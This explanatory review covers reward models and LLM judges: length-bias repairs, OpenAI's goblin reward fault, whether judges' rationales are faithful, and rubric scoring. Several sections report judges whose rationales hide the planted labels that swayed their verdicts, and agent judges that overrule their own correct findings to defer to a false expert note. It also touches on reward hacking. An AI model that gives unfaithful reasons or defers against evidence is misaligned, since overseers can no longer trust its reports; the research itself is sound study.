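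| Test | Before | More ordinary data | Data against the six habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, resistance to tricks | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| JudgeBiasBench, resistance to biases | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBench, general accuracy | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

Ordinary data accounts for most of the improvement on the first benchmark but little on the second, so knowing the habits helped with some weaknesses more than others. The targeted data improved a newer Skywork model by only about one point on each measure of resistance.

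### From a wrong score to a fix

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) detected an error from reward model scores and then applied a repair. For each grade-school math problem, they collected three answers: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct one expanded to about 480 words. A reward model that scores answers by correctness should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often.

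An older reward model showed the familiar bias towards length, choosing the correct answer much more often when that answer was wordy. Several newer models did the opposite, more often scoring the short wrong answer above the long correct one. Fein and colleagues suspect overcorrection, because developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for long answers.

To repair the score without retraining, they looked for a direction in the hidden state that represents wordiness. They averaged the final hidden states of the wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for the shorter correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, the repair removes it from every hidden state h before computing the score:

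h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the reward is w · h + b, this is the same as changing the weights, because

w · h′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p) = [w − (w · p) p] · h

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, the first for wordiness and the second for correctness. With hidden state h = (2, 1) and weights w = (−0.5, 1), a wordy correct answer scores 0. Removing the wordiness direction from h raises the score to 1, as would setting the first weight to zero. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the weights of this final layer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for bias when the model scores a response, and covers five biases of style, including length and the number of paragraphs.

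The repair by Fein and colleagues reduced both the older model's preference for wordy answers and the newer models' penalty on them. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to new math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The team had decided in advance to tolerate a drop of up to 5 points, which is generous, since the top five models on that leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

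The investigation does not identify the original cause. Overcorrection is plausible because the newer models were trained on curated data, but confirming it would require training a copy on uncurated data. The direction for wordiness also depends on the examples used to define it, and the team had to compute a new one for open-ended questions.

The same method failed to correct undeserved agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models preferred the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions, or caused other problems. No single direction seems to represent only undeserved agreement.

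### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

Developers often discover a fault in a reward only through the behavior of the policy trained on it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the first sign was a rise in odd metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. A few models later, OpenAI noticed that many of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

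OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of datasets. Goblins also became more common without the Nerdy personality, probably because the habit spread in training and because later models learned from text written by earlier ones. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

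The comparison showed which reward was faulty but not why it favoured goblins. The reward may have favoured the word itself, or outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy prompt explicitly called for playful language. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the text again would distinguish these explanations. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a scalar model or a generative judge, but the test would work on either.

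### Is a scalar model easier to audit than a judge?

In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argued that scalar models have an advantage in audits. A scalar model usually needs no instructions, so an auditor doesn't have to wonder whether a different prompt template would have changed the score. Anyone who can write two contrasting texts can find out which one the model scores higher and by how much. Lambert also likes that nobody has to ask a model for its opinions and treat the answer as an explanation.

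An example in the same post shows the weakness of this position. Lambert scored a sentence after adding each word. "I love to walk the dog, what do" scored 1.26, adding "you" raised it to 2.38, and then adding "like" lowered it to 1.18. Lambert could not explain the jumps. Zhang and colleagues' main objection is that, without reasons, it is hard to tell whether a reward model has learned human values or a coincidence in its training data.

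Much of the advantage Lambert describes comes from the lack of written reasons, which a generative judge can also omit. If its template asks only for a score, an auditor can read the probabilities of the possible scores in one pass and run most of the same tests. When a judge does write reasons, and they reflect how it reached its verdict, they may suggest a cause that no one had thought to test. Lambert expected generative reward models to match or surpass scalar ones in the long term.

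Either kind of audit requires access to the grader. When Lambert wrote the post, he knew of only about ten reward models that the public could download, none from a leading lab. Researchers now have many more to study, but the graders behind commercial chatbots mostly remain private. For example, only OpenAI could look up how the reward had scored the goblins that users saw in ChatGPT's answers.

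## Tests of whether a judge's rationale explains its verdict

Researchers check a judge's rationale in two ways. Some compare its reasons with those a careful person gives for the same choice. Others test whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced the verdict.

A rationale can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer about bond purchases only for its length. Its remark that LLaMA's answer was repetitive would then match a human reader's reason but be unfaithful. If GPT-4 instead chose Vicuna's answer because it judged the answer accurate, that reason would be faithful but wrong, since the answer got the effect on mortgage rates backwards. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise says that reasoning in general may reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect.

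### Matching a judge's reasons with human ones

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen group measured how closely judges' rationales match human reasons. They started with HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into single points and remove repetitions and general remarks, then kept only comparisons with three to seven points.

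Each judge then lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and names a winner. Another language model compares every human point with every reason on the judge's list and scores the match from 0 to 1. A reason gets full credit only if it cites the same fault with the same evidence, and a vague version gets nothing. Each reason can match only one human point, so a judge can't cover several points with one broad complaint. The method picks the set of matches with the highest total and computes

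rationale consistency = total of matched scores / number of human points

The benchmark result is the average over all comparisons.

In one comparison, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips. The ads had to say that playing a game in advance relieves stress, and they had a "count limit" of 100. The annotator preferred response B, noting that response A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

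OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. The larger model, o3, identified the missing name, the excess length and the idea missing from B, which were three of the four points, and scored 0.75. o3-mini credited B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but didn't count the characters in either response. It recovered none of the four points and scored 0.

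The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Models with higher accuracy usually had higher consistency too, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 percent lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's consistency was also well below Gemini 3 Pro's.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term normally means that a model hides its goals during training, and nothing in this experiment suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

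The ranking of judges seems fairly robust. Scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model, and rankings were similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). A score of 0.4 is harder to interpret, because a second careful person would probably also miss some of the first person's points, and a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotator left out.

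### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Developers usually train generative judges by rewarding correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that this made the reasons worse, so they multiplied two rewards:

reward = reward for reasons × reward for verdict

The verdict receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the judge gets no reward for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. The reward for reasons is higher when those that match the annotator's come early in the judge's list. Suppose the annotator made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the second and third reasons had matched instead, the reward would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.29.

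| Judge | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

When rewarded only for its verdicts, the judge increasingly picked a winner and praised it, and more of its criticisms were too vague to check. The combined reward reversed both trends. It raised consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, so most of what the judge learned about human reasons may be specific to that dataset.

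The judges' verdicts improved too. On JudgeBench, the larger of two judges scored 82.0 percent, compared with 75.7 percent when trained on verdicts only, and the smaller scored 79.1 percent, compared with 70.0. The team also used the larger judge as the reward for training a policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests, this policy scored 69.1, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On the other part, the difference between their scores, 21.2 and 19.1, was within the margin of error.

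None of these numbers measures faithfulness, because a judge could learn to list the reasons a person would give and still choose for other reasons. The gain on JudgeBench is indirect evidence that the better reasons helped, since the judge writes them before its verdict. However, a more detailed reward may also have improved the network in ways that don't depend on the written text. In another run, which rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from them.

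Human explanations are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used them for only 12,000 of 60,000 training comparisons. Their concern is that a judge has just two verdicts to choose from, so an unreliable critique often earns the reward by luck. They trained a second model on the human explanations to predict which points a good critique of any given pair should cover, and a third to check whether the judge covered them, omitted them or got them wrong. With m points correct, u omitted and e wrong, a critique scores

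2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets two of four points right scores 0.67 if it omits the other two and 0.50 if it gets them wrong. This score adds to the reward only if the verdict is correct. If all the judge's attempts on a pair pick the wrong winner, it tries again with a list of what it missed, but isn't told which response should win. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on seven benchmarks than with earlier methods that rewarded human-like reasons. These methods are also designed to produce agreement with people, and they don't show what caused a verdict.

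### Wrong verdicts come with matching reasons

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could recognize a wrong verdict by a rationale that doesn't fit it. The test used 12 judges and 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators had compared each pair on five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality, and explained each choice.

In one part of the study, people read 390 of the judges' rationales without seeing the question or the responses, and stated which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87 percent of the rationales and the correct one from only 2 percent. The rationales almost always argued for the judge's verdict, so someone who reads only the rationale will rarely notice a mistake. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with one annotator, whose work a colleague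 reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

Comparing rationales with human annotators' reasons gave a better signal. On an automated measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21 to 23 percent of the annotators' reasoning, compared with 36 to 39 percent for correct verdicts. But anyone who has the annotators' reasons for a pair also has their verdict, so this comparison is more useful for evaluating a judge than for checking new verdicts.

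A judge's score can match its rationale less closely than its choice between two responses does. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had judges grade students' solutions to math problems. In two of the published examples, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too many points. Because the critique was correct, a teacher who read it could catch the scoring mistake.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the rationale

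To test whether a rationale explains a verdict, researchers need to know something that caused the verdict. They can add an irrelevant label to the judge's input, check whether the verdict changes, and, if it does, check whether the rationale mentions the label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The team added invented labels after the two texts, for instance that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then showed the judge each pair again with the labels swapped. If a judge picks the first story in 80 percent of pairs when it is labelled "new" and in 50 percent when it is labelled "old", the shift towards "new" is 30 percentage points. The team also counted how many rationales mentioned the label.

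| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift towards the first label | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | New or old | Factual | 32 points | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Human or AI author | Stories | 45 points | 1.5% |
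| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Black or white author | Factual | −3 points | 46% |

An accurate rationale need not mention a label that made no difference to the verdict, so these rates shouldn't be expected to reach 100 percent. But Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date of a story, even though the date had a very large effect on its choices. In the last row, Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it had almost no effect on the verdicts. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

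An earlier study by the same group, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mention of a label in any condition. In both studies, some labels, such as "expert", could be sensible evidence for a judge that can't check the facts itself, but a complete rationale would still have to mention them.

The experiment's main weakness is that Marioriyad and colleagues told the judges to give their choice first and then a brief reason, so the reasons can't have influenced the choices. This tests how well judges explain a verdict they have already given, and a judge that reasons first might be more open about the label. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

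*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the further objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a "2025" label might lead a judge to read a story more generously and find its prose more vivid. "More vivid prose" would then be a real step toward the verdict, but an auditor who read it would not learn that the label mattered.

Language models are also error-prone at counting mentions, because a rationale may repeat a hint only to reject it. In the same paper, a small model checked whether reasoning cited a hint as an influence on the answer. Human annotators agreed with 36 percent of the cases it flagged, compared with 80 percent of those GPT-4o flagged.

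### Changing the labels but keeping the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked for changes in a judge's explanation even where the verdict stayed the same. The judges compared two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from older software that extracts sentences. The summaries had no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge.

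If a judge picks the same summary with no labels and with swapped labels, its explanation should also stay roughly the same, because the texts haven't changed. Tapwal and colleagues tested this by representing each explanation's meaning as a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the two versions. They also checked whether the explanation moved closer to a description of the summary that the false label favoured. They report that labels and badges substantially affected both verdicts and explanations. If an explanation changes to fit a false label that didn't affect the verdict, it is a poor guide to how the judge decided.

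Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary under criteria such as accuracy, citing passages from the source document as evidence. It then scores the summaries from these notes alone, without being able to edit the notes, and the scores determine the ranking. The researchers found that this made verdicts and explanations much more stable than asking the judge for a choice and an explanation. The notes can still be biased, though, if the judge sees the labels while writing them.

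### Removing or replacing the reasons

A more direct test changes the rationale and checks whether the verdict changes too. Researchers were slow to test judges this way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, discusses several studies of judges' explanations and notes that none examined faithfulness. Some measured properties such as coherence and stability, and others didn't evaluate the explanations at all.

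The simplest test is to remove the rationale. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that normally gave reasons before their verdict were asked for the verdict alone. Most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52 percent, while DeepSeek-V3 and some other strong models stayed stable or improved. Writing out reasons evidently affects the verdicts of weaker judges, but some strong judges may be able to reach the same verdict without doing so.

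A judge may benefit from the extra computation of writing a rationale, whatever the rationale says, so removing the rationale can't show whether its content matters. The grader CLoud, for instance, gave nearly the same scores after quite different critiques.

*RFEval* (2026) describes a stricter test for reasoning models in general. The researcher inserts reasoning that argues for a different conclusion and lets the model continue. The model counts as faithful only if the insertion changes its later reasoning or its answer, and if its reasoning agrees with its answer both with and without the insertion. For a judge, one could insert an argument that LLaMA's answer about bond purchases is better and see whether the judge still picks Vicuna's. A judge that ignored the insertion would fail, but one that adopted any inserted argument would pass and be easy to manipulate, so accuracy needs a separate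 check.

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict depends heavily on the reasoning text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that such a judge decides during its reasoning and then copies that decision into the verdict. The stated reasons can therefore determine the verdict and still be incomplete, because a hidden cue may have shaped the reasoning.

### A case where the record exposes the cause

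Some judges can use tools to check an AI agent's work, and they leave a long record of what they did. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four such judges a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's own verdict without the note. The judges worked on five datasets where tests could establish whether the agent had succeeded. They judged each case three times with the note and three times without it, and the majority verdict from each set of three counted.

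The note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived whether or not it saw the note, but when it saw the note, it deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

Three language models classified each harmful reversal by comparing the judge's records with and without the note. In 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overruled it to agree with the note, as in the database case. The two smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. These shares depend on the classifying models, one of which was Opus 4.7 itself.

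Unlike in the experiments with labels, a reviewer who reads the whole record here can often see what went wrong, because the final verdict contradicts a finding the judge already wrote down. The reviewer can confirm that finding by counting the rows. A short summary written after the verdict could easily leave out the contradiction.

Asking for evidence did little to prevent this. A checklist that required Sonnet 4.6 to cite a specific observation for each requirement lowered its harmful reversals only from 18 to 16 percent. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews lowered them to 5 percent, but it also lowered the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30 to 12 percent. The checklist resembles the first step of Proof-Before-Preference, but its small effect doesn't refute that method, since the judge still had the expert's opinion when it decided.

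### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

Human judges leave influences out of their explanations too. *Judge AI* (2026) revisits an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn, in which court judges decided a case and explained their reasoning in a brief paragraph. Sympathy seemed to influence the decisions, but none of the judges mentioned it. Courts still require written reasons, and an appeal can succeed because a stated reason is wrong, without proof of what the judge was thinking.

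A rationale from an AI judge can serve the same purpose if it makes claims that a reviewer can check. In the advertising example, o3 wrote that response A breaks the 100-character limit. Its first ad has 95 characters without hashtags and 119 with them, so the claim is true if hashtags count. The rationale is useful even if o3 actually picked B for its emoji. "Response B is more detailed" gives a reviewer much less to check, and rewarding only correct verdicts encouraged reasons like that.

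*Counsel* (2026) applies this idea to judges that look for errors in the work of AI agents. People check each error a judge flagged, including its location and whether the critique is sound. They review only records with flagged errors, which saves a lot of work but can't show how many errors the judges missed. A rationale has the same limitation in an appeal, because the reviewer can refute a false claim but may never learn about a fault the judge overlooked.

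The reviewer can also be another model. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a model from a different family receives the original input and the first judge's full reasoning and verdict, then gives its own verdict. This could work well for reversals like those in the database case, where the evidence in the record contradicts the verdict. But the second model also receives any misleading note in the input.

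A judge from another model family may not make independent errors. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, when one of the five best judges was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69 percent of the time. Judges from the same family agreed only slightly more often than judges from different families.

### Do rationales help people catch mistakes?

A person who reviews a verdict has to notice when the reasons are bad. The closest experiment tested people on answers to math problems rather than verdicts on responses. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. Each student judged whether 16 answers to competition problems were correct, and saw a model's written solution for eight of them.

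The students were right 83.6 percent of the time without the solution and 80.9 percent with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so the solutions may have had no effect, but they clearly didn't make the students much better at catching errors. The solutions helped less capable reviewers more. Three language models that had to answer immediately were right 55 percent of the time without the solution and 85 percent with it. When they could reason first, they also reached 85 percent without it.

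Training a model on preferences can make its errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues studied wrong answers to grade-school math problems. Language model reviewers had accepted these answers when they saw no written solution. When the reviewers also saw solutions from an early version of the model Tulu 3.1, they rejected 72 percent of the answers. With solutions from the version trained on preferences, they rejected only 60 percent. Across models, the most accurate tended to write the solutions that helped least in telling right answers from wrong ones.

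Rewording the solutions or adding statements of confidence didn't help, but adding new information did, such as contradictions with the model's other attempts at a problem or the results of an outside fact-check. The same might work for judges, since comparing critiques from several runs could reveal where they disagree.

Rationales can also make people more confident in a mistake. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations led people to agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial that may show a similar effect on peer reviewers. Four reviewers who saw the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the ratings together, but four ratings could also be this close by chance.

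One precaution is to have reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the rationale. Zhu and colleagues report that making people think first reduced their overreliance on AI but didn't make them better at knowing when to rely on it.

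## Experiments on changing the criteria without retraining

A grader's criteria have to change when a review shows that it rewards the wrong thing or when the developer's needs change. Suppose a software company uses one chatbot for customer support and for its own research staff, and someone asks it why a data export failed. One response gives the fix in two sentences. Another also explains the cause, lists exceptions and describes how to check the logs. Both are correct, but the support team wants short answers and the research team wants detailed ones.

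If one team wants detailed answers and a support team wants short ones, a scalar reward model still gives both the same scores for the same texts, so one team gets the wrong winner whenever their preferences differ. The usual remedy is to train a second model on new pairs in which people preferred the short response. With a generative judge, the support team can instead change the instruction from "Prefer detailed answers" to "Prefer the shortest answer that solves the problem".

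The team could also add that sentence to the scalar model's prompt. In the RMGAP study, scalar models picked up style preferences from the user's request. But a rule written for a grader is probably much rarer in preference data than a user's request, so a scalar model may not apply it correctly.

### Fifty principles that were new to the grader

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything, a generative judge with 8 billion parameters, to apply whatever principle it receives. A principle is a short instruction, such as to favour concise language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

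RABench uses prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models answered them while trying to follow a principle. Four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm combined their verdicts into one ranking, built around the longest sequence that enough judges supported. Two people then checked each ranking. The 1,002 rankings that both accepted contain 31,806 pairs.

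RewardAnything reads all the responses to a prompt, reasons in text, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Its training reward came mostly from agreement with similar combined verdicts, with larger penalties for larger mistakes. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

| Grader | Kind | Pairs in the right order |
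|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 63.0% |
| GRM, 3 billion parameters | Scalar | 64.8% |
| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 | Scalar | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative, prompted | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative, prompted | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Generative, prompted | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative, prompted | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | Generative, trained on principles | 81.9% |
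| RewardAnything with its reasoning turned off | Generative, no reasons | 73.9% |
| The same judge, trained and tested without principles | Generative | 67.4% |

RewardAnything started as Qwen3-8B, so training on principles added more than 10 points. Before that training, Qwen3-8B was no better than the best scalar model. Accuracy fell to 62.3 percent when Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to copy the correct verdicts instead of rewarding its own attempts.

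The comparison may be unfair to the scalar models, because Yu and colleagues don't say whether they gave those models the principles on RABench. In a separate test on RM-Bench, they supplied the principle as a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The scalar models seem to have made little use of the principles on RABench, since a judge that never saw any scored 67.4 percent (last row of the table), within the scalar models' range. A grader can score well above 50 percent without the principle, probably because stronger chatbots both write better answers and follow principles more closely.

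Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against correct answers that these models had helped to set. This may have raised their scores, though Gemini still reached only 72.8 percent. RewardAnything has a milder form of the same advantage, since it was trained on verdicts produced in much the same way. The human check doesn't remove the problem, because the annotators only decided whether a finished ranking was acceptable. People who ranked the responses from scratch might have produced a different order.

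Turning off RewardAnything's reasoning lowered its accuracy by 8 points, and by 14 on math. This suggests that reasoning helps a judge apply an unfamiliar principle. However, RewardAnything had been trained to reason before every verdict, and a judge trained from the start to answer directly might have come closer to its full accuracy.

### The wording of a principle

Yu and colleagues also varied the principle on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which pairs a plain correct response with a detailed wrong one. RewardAnything was right 82.5 percent of the time when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6 percent when it could use length to break ties. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance.

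A list of goals, such as "Good responses should be accurate and detailed," sometimes led to worse verdicts than a vague instruction like "Good responses are preferred." The best principles also explained what to do when goals conflict. If the support team wants correct, short answers, its principle should therefore also say that a wrong answer always loses to a correct one and that length matters only between correct answers.

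New criteria can also displace old ones that the developer still wants. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. RewardAnything gave 1 point out of 5 to a serious refusal and 2 points to a response that opened playfully and then listed tools for the theft, but its final ranking put the refusal higher. A policy trained on the scores would therefore learn the opposite preference from one trained on the ranking. A developer who reads the output can spot the contradiction and add a rule about harmful requests.

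### Cheaper ways to adapt a scalar model

A scalar model doesn't always need full retraining. If it has separate heads for different qualities, as ArmoRM does, a developer can change how much each head counts. Suppose both responses about the failed export score 4 for correctness, and the short one scores 1 for wordiness and the detailed one 3. The two teams could use these totals:

support score = correctness − 0.5 × wordiness
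research score = correctness + 0.5 × wordiness

The short response scores higher for support (3.5 to 2.5), and the detailed one scores higher for research (5.5 to 4.5). Changing the criteria this way takes no training or extra compute. It works only for qualities that already have a head, so a team that wants every refund answer to mention the deadline would need another method.

Another option is to keep the network fixed and train only a new final layer. The developer runs each response through the network once, stores its hidden state h, and finds weights w that minimize

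−log σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)) + λ · ‖w − w₀‖²

averaged over the new pairs. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalizes the squared distance from the old weights w₀, with a strength of λ. Without it, a few hundred pairs could not determine the 4,096 weights of a typical final layer, since many different weights would fit them equally well. Fitting takes very little compute once the hidden states are available. But a new final layer can only use features that the hidden state represents in a simple way. The repairs by Fein and colleagues suggest that wordiness is such a feature, while undeserved agreement with the user is not.

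A developer who needs deeper changes can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the layers of a fixed network. A common type of adapter represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million numbers, the two thin matrices may have only 65,536 numbers between them. Each team can keep its own adapter and share the rest of the model. An adapter trained on a small set of examples can still learn the wrong criterion. If a team wants to reward short responses, but the short responses in its twenty training pairs also happen to be friendlier, the adapter may learn to reward friendliness.

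RABench doesn't compare any of these methods with a judge that gets new instructions, because its scalar models received no examples for the new principles. A fairer test would give each scalar model a few dozen pairs per principle and account for the work of collecting them.

Exam grading offers some evidence that training is still worthwhile when the criteria stay the same. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for grading with rubrics and tests it on chemistry answers that people had graded against 27 yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash was right 78.0 percent of the time with the criteria alone and 80.7 percent with five graded examples. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers, reached 86.8 percent. The generative judge would still be easier to use for a new question with no graded answers.

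### Scoring with a rubric

With a principle, the judge decides for itself how to combine several goals. With a rubric, it judges each criterion and a formula combines the results. Chen and colleagues call a rubric "analytic" if it grades several qualities separately and "atomic" if it reduces each criterion to a yes/no check. For yes/no checks, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use a weighted average:

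score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w_K)

Here a is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The two teams could write these rubrics:

| Team | Criterion | Weight | Short response | Detailed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Gives the correct fix | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Support | Has at most 50 words | 3 | Yes | No |
| Support | Says what to do next | 2 | Yes | Yes |
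| Research | Gives the correct fix | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Research | Explains the cause | 3 | No | Yes |
| Research | Lists exceptions | 2 | No | Yes |

With the support rubric, the short response scores 10/10 = 1.0 and the detailed one scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. With the research rubric, they score 0.5 and 1.0. Neither team needs new preference data, and each can later change one line of its rubric without changing the rest.

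Autorubric also allows negative weights for faults. If the support team subtracts 4 points for inventing a product feature, a response that meets all three criteria but invents a feature scores (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6. The formula divides only by the positive weights and limits the score to between 0 and 1.

### Breaking ties with probabilities

Yes/no checks produce many ties, since any two short responses that pass all the support team's checks score 1.0. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite apply them. On IFBench, a set of response pairs that tests whether a grader notices broken instructions, the judge picked the better response 66.2 percent of the time when it saw both, but only 33.6 percent of the time when it scored each separately. The second figure is below chance, probably because ties counted as errors, as in RMGAP.

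RUBRIC-ARROW replaces each 0 or 1 with the judge's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false". Suppose two responses pass all three support checks. The judge gives "true" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 for the first response, and 0.97, 0.80 and 0.70 for the second, with the rest going to "false". The differences are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80 for the first response and 0.94, 0.60 and 0.40 for the second. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the weighted averages are 0.92 and 0.73, so the first response wins.

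These probabilities measure how confident the judge is that a response meets a criterion, not how well the response meets it. A 49-word answer and a 20-word answer both satisfy a 50-word limit, but the 49-word answer might get a lower probability only because the judge is bad at counting.

The published counts allow a check on whether the probabilities help. The middle row below is the expected result of keeping every yes/no verdict and tossing a coin for each tie:

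| | InfoBench, 488 pairs | IFBench, 444 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ties with yes/no scores | 140 | 115 |
| Correct with yes/no scores and coin tosses | 382 | about 312 |
| Correct with probabilities | 408 | 315 |

The probabilities clearly helped on InfoBench, another test of instruction following. On IFBench, they broke 68 of the 115 ties correctly, while random numbers broke 67 correctly. They also reversed 21 correct verdicts and fixed only 13 wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge's confidence is meaningful, but the IFBench counts don't support this for ties.

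RUBRIC-ARROW normally writes its own criteria. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes a rubric for each prompt, and another uses it to score each response. The copies take turns training on preference pairs. The rubric-writing copy receives a reward when its rubric leads the other copy to score the preferred response higher, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. The average across ten benchmark scores rose from 69.3 before this training to 73.1 after it. People can read the resulting criteria, but the system still learns them from preference data, much like a scalar model does. A team that wants its own criteria would have to supply its own rubric, and the published tests don't cover that use.

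### What a record of each criterion adds to an audit

Autorubric calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that a good impression of the tone, for example, can't influence the verdict on accuracy. Each call returns a verdict and a reason of one or two sentences. The judge can also answer that it has too little information. Longer rubrics need more calls, and judging sixteen responses on three criteria takes 48.

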